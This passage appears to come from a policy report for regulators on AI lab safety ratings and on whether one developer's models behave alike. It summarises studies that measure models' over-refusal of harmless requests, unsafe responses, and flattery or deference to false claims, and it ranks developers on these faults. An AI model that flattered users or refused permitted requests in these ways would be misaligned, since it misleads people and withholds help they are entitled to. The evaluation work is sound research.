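Other raters assess more than the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, and AI Lab Watch also rates companies' wider safety practices. Meta and Google DeepMind score almost the same in Stelling and colleagues' study, at 21% and 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A regulator using a 10% threshold would put the two companies in the same group based on the study's scores, but in different groups based on AI Lab Watch's.

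The two raters can disagree without either having made a mistake. A company's document may be better than its practices, and each rater must choose its own criteria and weights. Before using a rating, a regulator should decide whether it wants to know what a company has promised or what the company does.

None of these ratings measures how much harm a company's models could do. Cohere's low score doesn't make it the most dangerous of the twelve, because a company with a weak framework and modest models may pose less risk than one with a better framework and a model that can break into hardened systems. A low rating is therefore a poor basis for choosing a company's risk tier, though it is a good reason to inspect that company's procedures first.

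### Whether one developer's models behave alike

If a developer's models were all similar, a regulator could learn about many of them by testing a few. Jukiewicz found that AI graders mostly clustered by developer, which suggests some similarity, but only in marking homework. Two studies from 2026 cover behaviour more relevant to safety.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* covered 21 downloadable models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it responded unsafely to harmful ones. A developer whose models refuse a lot therefore does not necessarily have safer models.

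The study found little variation within the Llama and Qwen families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the share of harmless requests that the small models refused on one test rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, and their rate of unsafe responses stayed below 0.12%. Every Qwen generation tested refused few harmless requests.

The differences between the two families were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals and 0.14 for unsafe responses), as we would expect with only three models in each family. With a fourth model in each family and the same averages and spread, the *p*-value for refusals would fall to about 0.03. The result is suggestive, but the sample is too small for us to be confident in it.

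The low variation in unsafe responses is also limited evidence of similarity, because both families had rates close to zero on this test, which left little room for their models to differ. A harder test might reveal larger differences. According to the study, the pattern may not hold for future generations, because a developer can change how it trains its models.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* examined 18 models from six developers between February and June 2026. Each model filled in blanks in short passages by choosing from fixed options. One blank measured a behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others were usually decoys to hide the purpose of the test. A passage might describe a professor making a false claim, with options ranging from correcting him to deferring to him.

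On 14 of the 18 scales, one end represents a clear fault, such as flattery or overconfidence. Five developers had models in every one of these tests, and their average ranks were:

| Developer | Average rank (1 = least of the fault) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.64 |
| OpenAI | 2.29 |
| Mistral | 2.79 |
| Google | 3.79 |
| Meta | 4.50 |

The study measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.53, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.49 between the rankings on any two scales. Some of the scales overlap, because five concern forms of flattery or deference and two measure the same fault in opposite directions. If we combine each of these sets into one ranking, *W* is still about 0.50, so the overlap doesn't explain the agreement.

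But consistent ranks can come from small differences. On deference to authority, Mistral averaged 1.94 and Anthropic 1.59. If we picked one answer from each developer at random, Mistral's would be more deferential about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The study also found no consistent order among developers on scales without a right answer, such as attitudes to existing institutions.

The differences between one developer's models were about as large as the differences between developers. Meta had the worst average for giving weak and strong evidence equal weight, mostly because of one small model:

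| Model | Score for false balance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.23 |

A regulator that tested only the larger Llama 3.3 would have ranked Meta above Anthropic on this scale. Without the 8-billion-parameter model, Meta would move from last place to third.

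The comparison of developers also depends on which models the study tested. Anthropic's models included a flagship, while Google's were mostly smaller, faster ones. The study ran each test once per model, and nobody has shown that the scores predict behaviour outside the study. The decoys made no measurable difference to average scores, so they may not have hidden the purpose of the test from the models.

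Behaviour can also change between generations. In four comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same developer, the newer model showed less of the fault in 26 of 30 results. Smaller updates showed no clear pattern. The refusal audit found more stability across generations, but it measured different behaviour. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer whose models are stable in one behaviour will have models that are stable in others.

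### Using the developer to decide what to test first

The study of developer signatures calls a signature "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement". A regulator with limited time can use a signature to choose which models to test first. Suppose past tests suggest 20% of developer P's models and 5% of developer Q's will fail a safety test. Each developer has ten new models, and the regulator can test ten in total. If it tests all of P's, it should find two failures on average, compared with 1.25 if it tests five from each.

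If the regulator exempted all ten of Q's models from testing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them would have failed, assuming failures are independent. The 5% estimate may also be out of date, and the regulator would not find out if it stopped testing Q. It should therefore still test a few randomly chosen models from Q.

A regulator that can test only some of a developer's models should include the largest and the smallest. The small Llama behaved worst in its family, but a developer's largest model is usually its most capable, so its failures could do more harm. Neither study tested whether models from the same developer have similar dangerous capabilities, and the fact that they all tend to flatter users is no evidence that they can all design a pathogen.
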